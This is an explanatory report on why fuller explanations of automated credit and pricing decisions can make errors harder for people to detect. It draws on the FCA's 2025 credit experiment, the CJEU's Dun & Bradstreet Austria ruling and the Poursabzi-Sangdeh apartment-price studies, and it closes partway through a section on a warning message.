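# Why more information in an explanation can make errors in automated decisions harder to detect

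## Automated decisions, explanations and the three places an error can lie

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or largely determines, using facts about a person. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to screen job applications. A member of staff may approve the result, or one company may compute a score that another acts on. The person affected usually sees only a notice giving the outcome and some explanation of the reasons, and has to decide from that whether to accept or dispute the decision.

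In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. Her dispute with the firm reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reports that the firm had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information indicated very good credit standing, while the actual profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford even the €10. Something was wrong, but she could not tell whether the firm held false facts about her, had departed from its own method, or had a bad method.

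### One loan rule, three errors

An invented example helps separate these possibilities. A lender rejects any applicant with a debt collection account opened in the last 24 months. This is its decision rule, the conditions a system uses to turn facts about a case into an outcome. A collection account appears on a credit file when a creditor hands an unpaid bill to a collection agency. The rule's purpose is to avoid lending to people who will not repay. Ana applies on 1 June 2026, so the rule covers accounts opened since 1 June 2024. The lender refuses her application.

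Suppose Ana's notice lists a collection account from March 2025, but she has never had one. The credit agency has mixed up her file with a namesake's. This is an input error, meaning that the system used a false fact about the person. Ana can find it by comparing the notice with what she knows about her own life, without understanding the rule. But the lender has to show her the fact, and it has to be one she can check. She can check a dated collection account, but not the average default rate for her postcode, because she has no idea what the true figure is. A false fact also doesn't always change the outcome. If Ana did have a collection account, but from January 2025 instead of March, the correct date would lead to the same refusal.

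Now suppose the file is accurate. It shows one collection account, from February 2023, which was 40 months old when Ana applied. The system still refuses her, because a programmer typed 42 where the rule has 24. This is an application error, because the facts were right but the system did not follow the stated rule. Ana cannot find the error by comparing the notice with facts she knows, because every fact in it is true. She has to apply the rule herself, by counting the months since the account's date and checking that 40 is more than 24. To do that, she needs the rule, including its threshold. If the lender tells her only that it objects to "recent collection activity", she cannot know whether 40 months counts as recent.

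In the last version, the account is real and dates from January 2025, 17 months before the application. It began with a €40 phone bill sent to an old address. Ana paid the bill the day she heard of it and has not missed another payment in ten years. The facts are right and the system followed the rule, but the refusal is a poor decision because the rule doesn't take into account how large the debt was or whether she settled it. This is a rule error, meaning that the rule itself is unsound for the case. Finding it requires judging the rule against its purpose, by asking what the lender wants to know about Ana and whether the lender can learn it from the date of a collection account, given everything else about her. Both earlier checks pass, since the date matches her records and 17 is less than 24, so a careful reader could stop there and conclude that the decision was fine.

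Rule errors also leave more room for argument. The lender can reply that collection accounts predict default well across thousands of applicants. That may be true even if the rule misjudges Ana, since any short rule misjudges someone. Records can settle whether she had an account in March 2025, but calling the rule unsound for her requires a judgment about which facts should count. Researchers testing whether people can spot rule errors therefore need cases with an obvious flaw. Otherwise, some of the errors they count as missed will be disagreements about lending policy.

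### Understanding, confidence, detection and challenge

The explanation in Ana's notice can have four separate effects. She may understand it, meaning that she can work out what the system would do. A researcher could test this by asking her whether an applicant with a 30-month-old account would get the loan. She may feel confident that she could judge the decision or argue with it, which a researcher can learn only by asking her. She may detect an error, meaning that she concludes this particular decision is wrong and sees why. And she may challenge the decision by actually disputing it.

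Any of these can occur without the others. With the €40 phone bill, Ana can understand the rule perfectly and still detect no error. Confidence is an even less reliable sign that someone can detect errors. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, reported in *Credit where credit is due* that information about an algorithm's inner workings made people more confident in their ability to disagree with it, but that more information could also impair their ability to challenge errors. The paper therefore recommends testing the decisions people make in the relevant setting, rather than relying solely on what they report about their attitudes.

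Whether people challenge an error they have detected depends on factors that the wording of a notice can't change. The Austrian customer won a ruling from a federal court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU gave judgment in February 2025, in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. Many people would notice the same problem and let it go, while others would dispute any refusal on principle without having detected an error. In an experiment where disputing takes one click, detection and challenge are nearly the same thing. When a challenge takes an afternoon of filling in forms, people who detect an error may not dispute it, so a notice that does well in the laboratory may produce few disputes in practice.

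### Correct challenges and false alarms

A challenge is correct if the disputed decision is wrong; otherwise, it is a false alarm. Both need counting, because making readers suspicious of everything can increase the number of correct challenges. If a lender printed "we have probably made a mistake" on each letter, readers would dispute nearly every decision, whether it was right or wrong.

False alarms have a price of their own. Somebody at the lender has to reopen each file, and the applicant with a real grievance waits in the same queue as the rest. But the main reason to count them is diagnostic. Take 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and four groups of readers with invented results:

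| Readers | Wrong decisions challenged (of 20) | Right decisions challenged (of 80) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Readier to dispute | 16 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Readier to accept | 8 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Worse at telling wrong from right | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |

The last column is d′, a measure from signal detection theory, which is psychology's standard method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how willing they are to say "yes". It is calculated as d′ = z(correct challenge rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the baseline readers, d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. A d′ of zero means people dispute right and wrong decisions at the same rate.

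The bottom two groups each make eight correct challenges, a third fewer than the baseline, but for different reasons. The readers who are readier to accept can tell good decisions from bad ones as well as ever but are slower to object, while the others have lost some of that ability. An experiment that shows people only wrong decisions cannot separate the two cases, because it can count only correct challenges. A line encouraging people to object might bring the accepting readers back to the baseline, but it would not improve the others' ability to tell the decisions apart.

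Even together, the two counts don't show whether a reader has found the error. She may dispute a wrong decision for a mistaken reason, such as believing that a true date is false, and this still counts as a correct challenge. The only way to detect this is to ask people what they think went wrong.

### Why more explanation ought to help

People ordinarily expect fuller explanations to help them contest decisions, and the loan example shows why. Each check Ana might make needs different information: the facts the lender used, the rule and its threshold, or the facts the rule leaves out. Adding any of these to a bare notice lets her make a check she could not make before. More generally, a longer notice contains the shorter one, so a reader can skip any extra lines she doesn't need, and it is hard to see how she could end up worse off.

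Support for a right to explanation draws on the same idea. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argue for making this right statutory and report that the public wants it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Where Article 22 permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU held in the Austrian case that the main purpose of this entitlement is to let people use their Article 22 rights effectively.

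The court did not require a meaningful explanation to be exhaustive. An expert in the Vienna proceedings had wanted the firm to hand over the mathematical formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would do, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. So under the law, an explanation can already contain too much. But the court was concerned with explanations that people cannot follow, and anybody can follow Ana's 24-month rule.

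Those GDPR duties are in force, and the Commission's proposals to amend the regulation were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared. The EU's AI Act adds a right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86* text, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision, where other EU law does not already provide it. The right covers most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, a list of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. The 2026 Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date and does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on its wording the article already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply to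 Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, and it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Even after that date, the Omnibus generally leaves out systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. In the UK, a section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. Stricter limits remain for special category data such as health records, as Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) points out.

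In some experiments, explanations made it harder for people to find mistakes, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. The FCA researchers found that some fuller explanations of credit decisions left people worse at challenging errors. In earlier experiments, people who could see the internal workings of a model that priced apartments were less able to correct its large mistakes. The argument that a reader can simply skip the extra lines must therefore be wrong. Either reading them takes some of her time or attention, or they change what she does with the rest of the notice.

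## The 2025 credit experiment in which fuller explanations reduced correct challenges

In the FCA's credit experiment, members of the public read a lender's notice and decided whether to dispute the decision, as Ana has to do. Cameron Belton, then on the FCA's staff, ran the experiment with three FCA colleagues and two University of Warwick researchers, and the FCA published the results in February 2025. The team recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 2,200, each given a different kind of explanation. Everyone judged the same five credit card applications, in random order, and earned money for each correct answer.

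### What the participants saw

Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card. They read a profile of themselves, then a message from the lender giving the outcome and an explanation. The researchers told them to assume that the profile was true and warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors. Participants could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and afterwards they picked a reason from a list.

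Stating the decision rule made the most difference in Scenario 4. The applicant earns £180,000 a year, has no late payments, has paid off 100% of their credit and is using 11% of a £6,000 limit. They also have one debt collection account opened in the last 24 months, and the lender rejects them. Every group saw the applicant's full profile, including the income. The groups differed only in the explanation that came with the rejection.

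One group received the data-centric explanation, a table of all six pieces of data available to the algorithm. Each row gave the applicant's figure, the average for past applicants and the source. Readers could see that the applicant's income was about four times the average of £43,166, and that past applicants had an average of 0.10 collection accounts. They were warned above the table that the algorithm does not always consider all of this information, but they were not told which data it had used or how.

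The other three groups saw a table with a single row, because the algorithm had considered only the collection account. In the features-based explanation, this row showed the number of accounts (1), labelled as the "most important" information, and indicated that it had decreased the likelihood of approval. The combination explanation added the average (0.10) and the source (credit reporting agencies). The last group saw the combination table with the decision rule underneath: if the number of collection accounts opened in the last 24 months is "greater than 0.5 then Reject the application". Under this rule, one account is enough for rejection.

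These three explanations are fuller than the data-centric one only in what they reveal about how the algorithm works. In Scenario 4 they are much shorter and omit the applicant's income, though a reader could still find it in the profile. Moving from the data-centric explanation to any of the others therefore removes some information and adds other information. By contrast, the combination explanation only adds to the features-based one, and the fourth version only adds the rule to the combination.

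In all four messages, the lender also explained that its tool did not make decisions on its own and only helped staff find applications with a higher risk of not being repaid. It invited challenges but said it could reconsider only if the applicant gave "a valid, appropriate reason". A participant who thought the rule harsh but had found no mistake in the data may have wondered whether that objection would qualify.

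### How the researchers decided which decisions were wrong

The researchers produced the decisions with a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no tests on their data. They used the FCA's credit file data to build the tree, which predicts whether someone will miss a scheduled payment in the next 12 months. The rule in Scenario 4 is one branch of this tree. It rejects anyone with a recent collection account, regardless of their other data.

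They then created five applicants:

| Scenario | Collection accounts, last 24 months | Late payments, last 24 months | Credit limit in use | Income | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11% | £40,000 | Accepted | None |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 96% | £21,117 | Rejected | None |
| 3 | 0 (lender's data: 1) | 0 | 11% | £40,000 | Rejected | Input error |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 11% | £180,000 | Rejected | Rule error: overreliance on one feature |
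| 5 | 0 | 1 | 80% | £280,000 | Rejected | Rule error: neglected feature |

The lender's data in Scenario 3 match those in Scenario 1 except for a collection account that the applicant never had. This was the only error participants could check directly, by comparing the explanation with the profile. In Scenario 5, the tree rejected the applicant based on their collection accounts, late payments, share of credit paid off and share of the limit in use, without using their income. The system applied its rule correctly in all five decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether stating the rule helps people notice when a system departs from it.

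Judging the rejections in Scenarios 4 and 5 to be wrong requires predicting whether the applicant would miss a payment, not just comparing two tables. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched their own prediction. To create the wrong decisions, they reviewed published work on common machine learning mistakes and invented applicants whom the tree would probably misjudge in those ways. Nobody could observe whether these applicants would have paid. A participant who "correctly" challenges one of these two rejections is therefore agreeing with the researchers that the applicant is a better risk than the tree predicts. The researchers acknowledge that lenders set their own criteria, and that the risk of missed payments is probably only one of them.

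### Fewer challenges to unsound rules

The table below shows the percentage of each group that judged each decision correctly, which means accepting it in Scenarios 1 and 2 and challenging it in the other three. The figures are unadjusted means from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025).

| Scenario | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination + rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
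| 1. Correct acceptance | 96.3 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| 2. Correct rejection | 93.6 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| 3. Input error | 92.5 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| 4. Overreliance on one feature | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| 5. Neglected feature | 51.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| All five | 82.1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 74.7 |

The main research note reports overall accuracy of 82% with the data-centric explanation and 3, 4 and 7 percentage points lower with the others. The unadjusted gaps are 2.3, 3.3 and 7.4 points. After rounding, the note's first two gaps match a regression that adjusts for age and sex, which gives 2.6 and 3.7 points. The note also reports 36% for the combination group in Scenario 5 and 93% in Scenario 2, where the annex reports 36.7% and 93.7%. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

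The overall score combines three different results. For the two correct decisions, the explanation made no significant difference, and more than nine in ten participants in every group accepted them. For the input error, the features-based and combination groups did almost 3 points better than the data-centric group. That gap is statistically significant but smaller than the 5 points the researchers had set as a meaningful difference before the experiment, after consulting policy and academic stakeholders. The large changes were in the two rule errors, where all three fuller explanations reduced correct challenges by 5 to 20 points. The researchers found the same pattern across age groups and for men and women.

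The researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the same as accepting a bad decision. They also counted missing answers as wrong for the 141 people who dropped out partway. So some of the 41% of the rule group who failed to challenge Scenario 4 may have been unsure rather than convinced that the lender was right.

Among participants who challenged the input error, 69% of the data-centric group picked the right reason, that the lender had the wrong information about them, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. The researchers still scored the rest as correct, although they had picked another reason or could give none. Counting only people who both challenged the decision and picked the right reason, the rate falls to about 64% in the data-centric group and about 76% in the features-based group, a much wider gap than the one in the table. So explanations that focused on the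 data the algorithm had used probably helped people find the false fact more than the challenge rates suggest.

In Scenario 5, 61% of challengers in the data-centric group gave the reason the researchers had in mind, that the algorithm had ignored an important piece of information. Only 41% to 45% did so in the other groups, which also made fewer challenges. The reasons given in Scenario 4 are less informative because two of the options overlap. An algorithm that relies on a single fact must also ignore the rest. No more than 19% of challengers in any group chose overreliance on one piece of information, while 79% across the groups said the algorithm had ignored something important. The researchers attributed the confusion to the similarity of the two options.

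### Adding one sentence to the explanation

The comparisons with the data-centric group cannot show which change in the explanation reduced correct challenges. Someone who received the features-based explanation in Scenario 4 learned that the algorithm had considered only the collection account. They also did not see the averages, the sources or five rows of data that the data-centric group saw. Any of these differences might have affected their judgment.

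The comparison between the combination explanation and the same explanation with the rule is much cleaner, because the message differed only in the rule and a short sentence introducing it. The researchers had planned this comparison in an internal protocol before they launched the experiment. Adding the rule reduced correct challenges to all three wrong decisions:

- For the input error, they fell from 95% to 93%.
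- For overreliance on one feature, they fell from 71% to 59%.
- For the neglected feature, they fell from about 37% to 31%.

Acceptance of the two correct decisions did not change significantly. Each group had about 2,200 people, which gives the 12-point fall in Scenario 4 a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

When the explanation included the rule, 12 fewer people in every hundred objected, so at least some people must have read the extra line. The fall is surprising because the rule revealed what was wrong with the decision. Readers of the combination explanation already knew that the algorithm had considered only the collection account and had counted it against them. The rule added that a single account was enough for a rejection, whatever else was true of the applicant.

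### Greater confidence and better comprehension, but worse judgment

After the five decisions, participants answered three questions about how the algorithm worked and four about their attitudes. The percentages below again come from the unadjusted means in the FCA's annex. The first two rows show how many participants felt confident disagreeing with a decision and how many thought they had enough information. The other rows show how many answered each comprehension question correctly.

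| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination + rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about disagreeing | 72.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Had enough information | 62.4 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Knew the algorithm's role | 45.8 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 33.9 |
| Knew the direction of an effect | 86.5 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.9 |
| Knew the most important factor | 67.5 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 85.4 |

The share of people satisfied with the amount of information rises from left to right, while overall accuracy falls. (The rise is misprinted in the main note as "between 12 and 12pp"; it should be 12 to 16pp.) Confidence has a less consistent relationship with accuracy. It was lowest in the most accurate group, but among the three fuller explanations it was slightly lower for people who saw the rule, who were the least accurate. More than nine in ten people in every group called the information important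 and helpful, so answers to those two questions differed little between explanations.

The researchers see a potential disconnect between how well people performed and how they rated their own abilities, but the wording of the questions supports a milder conclusion. The researchers asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong. Someone who knows the exact rule may well be better prepared to argue with the lender and still not notice when a decision is wrong. The researchers also asked whether people had enough information about how the decision was made. The rule group had been told exactly how it was made, so they were right to say yes. Neither question covered how many of the five decisions people thought they had judged correctly, which we would need to know to call them overconfident.

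Even if every participant answered accurately, a lender that chose between these explanations by asking customers whether they had enough information would have picked the one that led to the fewest correct challenges.

The clearest comprehension result was that about 84% to 86% of people who saw a fuller explanation knew that having fewer collection accounts was the change most likely to get the application accepted, compared with 67.5% of the data-centric group. The researchers expected this because the data-centric explanation did not rank the data by importance. The groups that understood the algorithm better in this respect detected fewer of its rule errors.

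Participants in every group did poorly on the question about the algorithm's role, and the rule group did worst. To score, participants had to say that the algorithm compares an applicant with similar profiles and flags high-risk cases for manual review. But the rule group had just read a rule that did not compare the applicant with anyone and ended with an instruction to reject. A participant could fairly conclude from that rule that the algorithm looks only at the applicant and rejects automatically, even though this contradicts the lender's opening paragraph. The rule group's low score may reflect this conflict as much as any failure to understand.

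It is unclear what the question about an effect's direction measured. In the main note and the FCA's data dictionary, the researchers describe it as a question about debt collection accounts, but the wording printed in the annex is about annual income, which the algorithm had not considered for that applicant. The rule group is also 1 point above the data-centric group in the note but 0.6 points below it in the annex. Neither difference is statistically significant.

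### What the design leaves open

Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the explanations is worse than a rejection with no explanation. The researchers considered including a group that got none, but decided it would not be very informative to ask people to judge a decision without telling them anything about how it was made. When they write that an explanation "impaired" people's judgment, they mean compared with another explanation. A group with no explanation might have been more useful than they thought, at least for the rule errors, because participants also had the full profile. They could have judged whether it made sense to reject an applicant with a £180,000 income and one collection account.

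Each kind of error also appears in only one scenario. The rule reduced correct challenges by 12 points in Scenario 4, where it had one condition and the applicant's other figures were excellent. The reduction was 5 points in Scenario 5, where the rule had four conditions and the applicant had a mixed record. We therefore can't tell whether the difference comes from the type of error, the length of the rule or the particular applicant.

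The evidence on false alarms is limited for a similar reason. Only Scenario 2 shows a correct rejection, and its applicant has four recent collection accounts and a late payment, and has used nearly all of their credit limit. Almost anyone would accept that decision, even if they were suspicious. Scenario 1 is even less useful, because few people would dispute being given the card they had asked for. An explanation could therefore make people much more willing to accept rejections without visibly changing the responses to these two scenarios.

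A more basic problem with Scenario 5 is that it is debatable whether the rejection was wrong. The applicant has a late payment, has paid off only 2% of their credit and is using 80% of a £2,000 limit. Their income of £280,000 suggests they can afford the card, since they could clear the £1,600 from a week's pay. But a reader might wonder why somebody with so much money has paid late and left the balance standing, or whether the income is real, since the data-centric table lists it as information the applicant provided. The researchers' model predicts missed payments, and being able to pay does not guarantee paying on time. Even the data-centric group was split, with 51% challenging the decision. If the lender was right to refuse, the ranking of the explanations in this scenario reverses, and the people who saw the rule judged best.

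The decision in Scenario 4 is much harder to defend, because every figure except the single collection account suggests that the applicant would pay. The rule also had its largest effect in that scenario. The finding that a stated rule can reduce correct challenges therefore does not depend on Scenario 5, although the size of the overall decline does.

The setting was also artificial. Three of the five decisions were wrong, presumably a far higher share than at a real lender, and participants knew that errors were possible and that they would be paid for correct answers. These conditions probably raised the number of challenges in every group. Comparing two tables on a screen is also easier than checking a notice against memory and records, as Ana has to do. The differences between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, but the researchers accept that these differences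 might also change with a more complicated product.

### The researchers' two hypotheses

According to the FCA's summary, the effects varied with the type of error in ways the researchers had not anticipated. After seeing this pattern, they proposed two hypotheses to explain it.

They call one of them the "salience of errors" hypothesis, which is that more information may make an error harder to spot simply because there is more to review. This report calls it the load account. The researchers apply it mainly to the input error, where the data-centric table surrounded the false collection account with more figures than the other explanations did. They add that this advantage could reverse if an algorithm considered many features, because the fuller explanations have more columns and would then contain more information than the data-centric one.

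Their other proposal, the "confirmatory information" hypothesis or rule-following account, is that showing people the decision logic may lead them to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether it was sound. The researchers suggest that participants may have let the algorithm decide what the rule should be and seen their own job as only judging whether it had been enforced. They use this hypothesis to explain the two rule errors, and think it fits both the higher confidence of the groups that saw the decision logic and the harm done by adding the rule. They say this harm also fits the load account, since the rule is one more thing to read.

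The researchers say they did not design the experiment to test mechanisms, and they describe their explanations of the results as speculative. The data they collected would make such a test difficult. The FCA's data dictionary lists only one measure of time, the total seconds each person spent on the experiment, so the data don't show how long anyone spent on a particular notice. People who accepted a decision could say that the algorithm had used the right data and decided appropriately, that they trusted it, or that they distrusted it but agreed in this case. None of these answers would distinguish someone who had checked that the lender followed its rule from someone who had thought about the rule and found it reasonable.

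## The case that too much information hides errors

According to the load account, a reader can't just skip the lines she doesn't need, because she can't tell that a line is unimportant until she has read it and worked out what it has to do with her case. Every line takes some of her attention, and she has only so much to give to a letter from a lender. Even if the extra lines are true, well written and useful to some other applicant, they do harm because they compete with the one fact that would have shown this applicant that her refusal was a mistake.

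### How extra detail could hide an error

There are at least three ways this could happen, which I will call limited checking, full working memory and distraction.

Limited checking means that people stop after a certain number of entries. Suppose one entry in a lender's notice is wrong, and a reader checks 12 entries picked at random. If the notice has 12 entries, she is certain to find the error. Her chance is still 92% with 13 entries, but it falls to 67% with 18. To halve her chance to 50%, the lender has to double the notice to 24 entries.

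This sketch leaves out that readers choose what to check. Ana would look at a debt collection account long before her postcode. If she always checks the debts, she will find a false one however long the notice is. A reader who starts at the top and gives up partway loses nothing when the lender adds lines at the bottom. People may also check more entries when there are more to check. The sketch also covers only errors that lie in a single entry, so it leaves out cases like Ana's €40 phone bill.

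Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and use at once. Its limits matter when an error shows up only in a combination of facts. To object to the phone bill refusal, Ana has to combine the size of the debt, how quickly she paid it and her ten years of payments, and consider what they suggest about a new loan. She might read every entry and still lose track of one while thinking about another. The strain depends on how many facts she has to combine, so a short rule with several conditions could strain her working memory more than a long list of unrelated facts.

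Distraction is when irrelevant detail draws attention away from the unusual fact. Prominence matters more than quantity, and a single bold line could be enough to distract a reader. Cutting other lines would not help much, but highlighting the unusual fact would.

In the FCA researchers' version of the load account, people miss errors simply because they have more to review. This is closest to the limited checking explanation, but the experiments the researchers cite in support fit the distraction explanation better.

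### The apartment-price experiments

Those experiments come from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021), which the FCA researchers call the work most similar to their own. The team ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and preregistered them, meaning it recorded its hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

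Everyone saw the same eight facts, or features, about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the floor area. Some participants had a model that used only two features. It calculated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Others had a model that used all eight. In each group, some people could see the formula with its dollar amounts, and the formula was hidden from the rest. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments, so that any difference in people's answers would come from the presentation. A fifth group had no model.

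The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million. This is a rule error, because adding $350,000 for every bathroom makes no sense in an apartment that small. Anyone shown the formula could work out that the bathrooms accounted for $1.05 million of the price. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no sale price. Instead, they took estimates further from the model's as better detection of the error.

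Before running the experiment, the researchers expected that seeing the formula would help. The average estimates for this apartment show the opposite:

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, formula shown | $1.48m | $1.38m |
| Experiment 1, formula hidden | $1.36m | $1.25m |
| Experiment 2, formula shown | $146,000 | $136,000 |
| Experiment 2, formula hidden | $132,000 | $122,000 |

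People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price. The difference in the first experiment is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but it is small. The published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread in how far people strayed from the model. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people, about 150 per group, and divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The effect appeared again, at about 0.34 standard deviations.

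The results were less clear for the other odd apartment, a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000 and that the two models priced at $1.19 million and $1.10 million. People who saw the formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's price in either experiment, but their estimates were further from the true price than those of people who didn't see it. People with no model were more accurate than people with one, although a model made people more accurate on ordinary apartments. So some of the harm came from seeing a wrong price, and seeing the formula added to it.

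### Why the effect disappeared and returned

The third experiment had 1,000 participants, about 200 in each of five groups. One group saw the model's prices labelled as coming from a "human expert", and the other four were the same as before. This time, the researchers asked people to price all twelve apartments before telling them about any model. Participants then saw the model's price for each apartment next to their own first estimate and could revise that estimate. People who saw the formula now corrected the prices of the odd apartments about as well as people who didn't.

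Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number one can see. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of what the model would say. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed well. On ordinary apartments in the first experiment, their guesses missed the model's price by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. They therefore had a high number in front of them for the apartment with three bathrooms. People with a hidden formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and anchored on a lower number. In the third experiment, everyone was looking at their own first estimate instead.

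The other reason is information overload. People who had to price an apartment on their own had already studied its layout before they saw a formula.

The fourth experiment was designed to remove the anchor. It had 800 participants, about 200 in each of four groups, used only the two-feature model, and dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price. For half of the participants, the researchers also added a message to the odd apartments pointing out that the layout was unusual. A new odd apartment had three bathrooms in just 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

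| | 726 sq ft | 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price | about $1.5m | about $1.1m |
| Formula shown, no message | $1.43m | $1.03m |
| Formula hidden, no message | $1.32m | $0.92m |
| Formula shown, message | $1.27m | $0.89m |
| Formula hidden, message | $1.27m | $0.84m |

As before, without the message, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices, by $110,000 for each apartment. These effects are about 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations. Nobody in this experiment guessed the model's price, so anchoring on that guess can't explain them. In the first experiment, the gap between the two-feature groups was $120,000 for the 726-square-foot apartment, so removing the anchor made little difference. The comparison is rough because the samples and the number of apartments differed, but anchoring was probably not the main cause.

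With the message, the gap disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the smaller apartment, it shrank from $110,000 to $50,000 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). The researchers say the difference disappeared, which slightly overstates the result for the smaller apartment.

### More detail did not do more harm

The visible eight-feature formula did not hide the error more than the visible two-feature formula. It should have if the amount of information were the problem, because it puts four times as many features' dollar amounts on the screen. In the first experiment, people who saw the eight-feature formula estimated $1.38 million on average, further from the model's price than the $1.48 million of people who saw the two-feature formula. The order was the same in the second experiment. The paper reports no direct test between these two groups, so the reversal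 could be chance, but neither experiment shows extra harm from the longer formula.

One objection is that people may distrust an eight-feature model more, or expect different things of it. The groups with hidden formulas show how much the number of features matters when there are no dollar amounts to read. In the first experiment, revealing the two-feature formula raised the average estimate by $120,000, and revealing the eight-feature formula raised it by $130,000. In the second, revealing either formula raised it by $14,000. So showing a formula did about the same harm whether the formula was short or long.

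The researchers' own statistical tests, which use each person's distance from the model's price instead of the average estimate, are consistent with this. The researchers found no significant evidence in either experiment that the effect of showing the formula depended on the number of features (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13). The first p-value is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that a moderate difference remains possible.

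A defender of the load account could reply that eight amounts overwhelmed people so much that they gave up on the formula and went back to looking at the apartment. This might be true, but it would mean that a long enough explanation protects people from the harm that a short one does, which seems inconsistent with the claim that more information hides errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take a different view and see the eight-feature group's results as support for overload. In analyses they had not planned in advance, they found that people who saw this formula were the worst at guessing the model's prices. On ordinary apartments in the first experiment, these people also strayed furthest from the model and made the least accurate estimates, with an average error of $248,000, compared with $232,000 to $234,000 in the other groups that had a model. These results are good evidence that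 eight amounts are hard to use, but they can't show that overload hid the error on the odd apartment. Straying from the model counts as success there, so a participant who strays because she is confused will look as though she noticed the third bathroom.

The results for ordinary apartments also help to separate worse judgment from a greater willingness to accept the model. In the first experiment, the estimates of people who saw a formula differed from the model's price on these apartments by $155,000 and $164,000 on average, slightly more than the $144,000 and $151,000 for people who didn't see one. They stayed closer to the model only when it was badly wrong. In signal detection terms, that looks like a reduced ability to tell good prices from bad ones. But in the third experiment, people who saw a formula moved 64% of the way from their own first estimate towards the model's price, compared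 with 55% and 60% in the groups with a hidden formula. So these experiments don't rule out a greater willingness to accept the model.

These results give little support to limited checking or full working memory as explanations, because both predict that a longer formula does more harm. Distraction fits better, because a visible formula of any length gives people something to study other than the apartment. Even two dollar amounts may be enough to distract them. The FCA researchers say the study found that the sheer amount of information made mistakes harder to detect. That goes beyond the data, because the harm did not grow with the amount.

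### What the message changed

The wording of the message appears in an earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018). The researchers used a line in red above the apartment to tell participants that it had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In a second line below it, they asked participants to take this "into consideration when making predictions".

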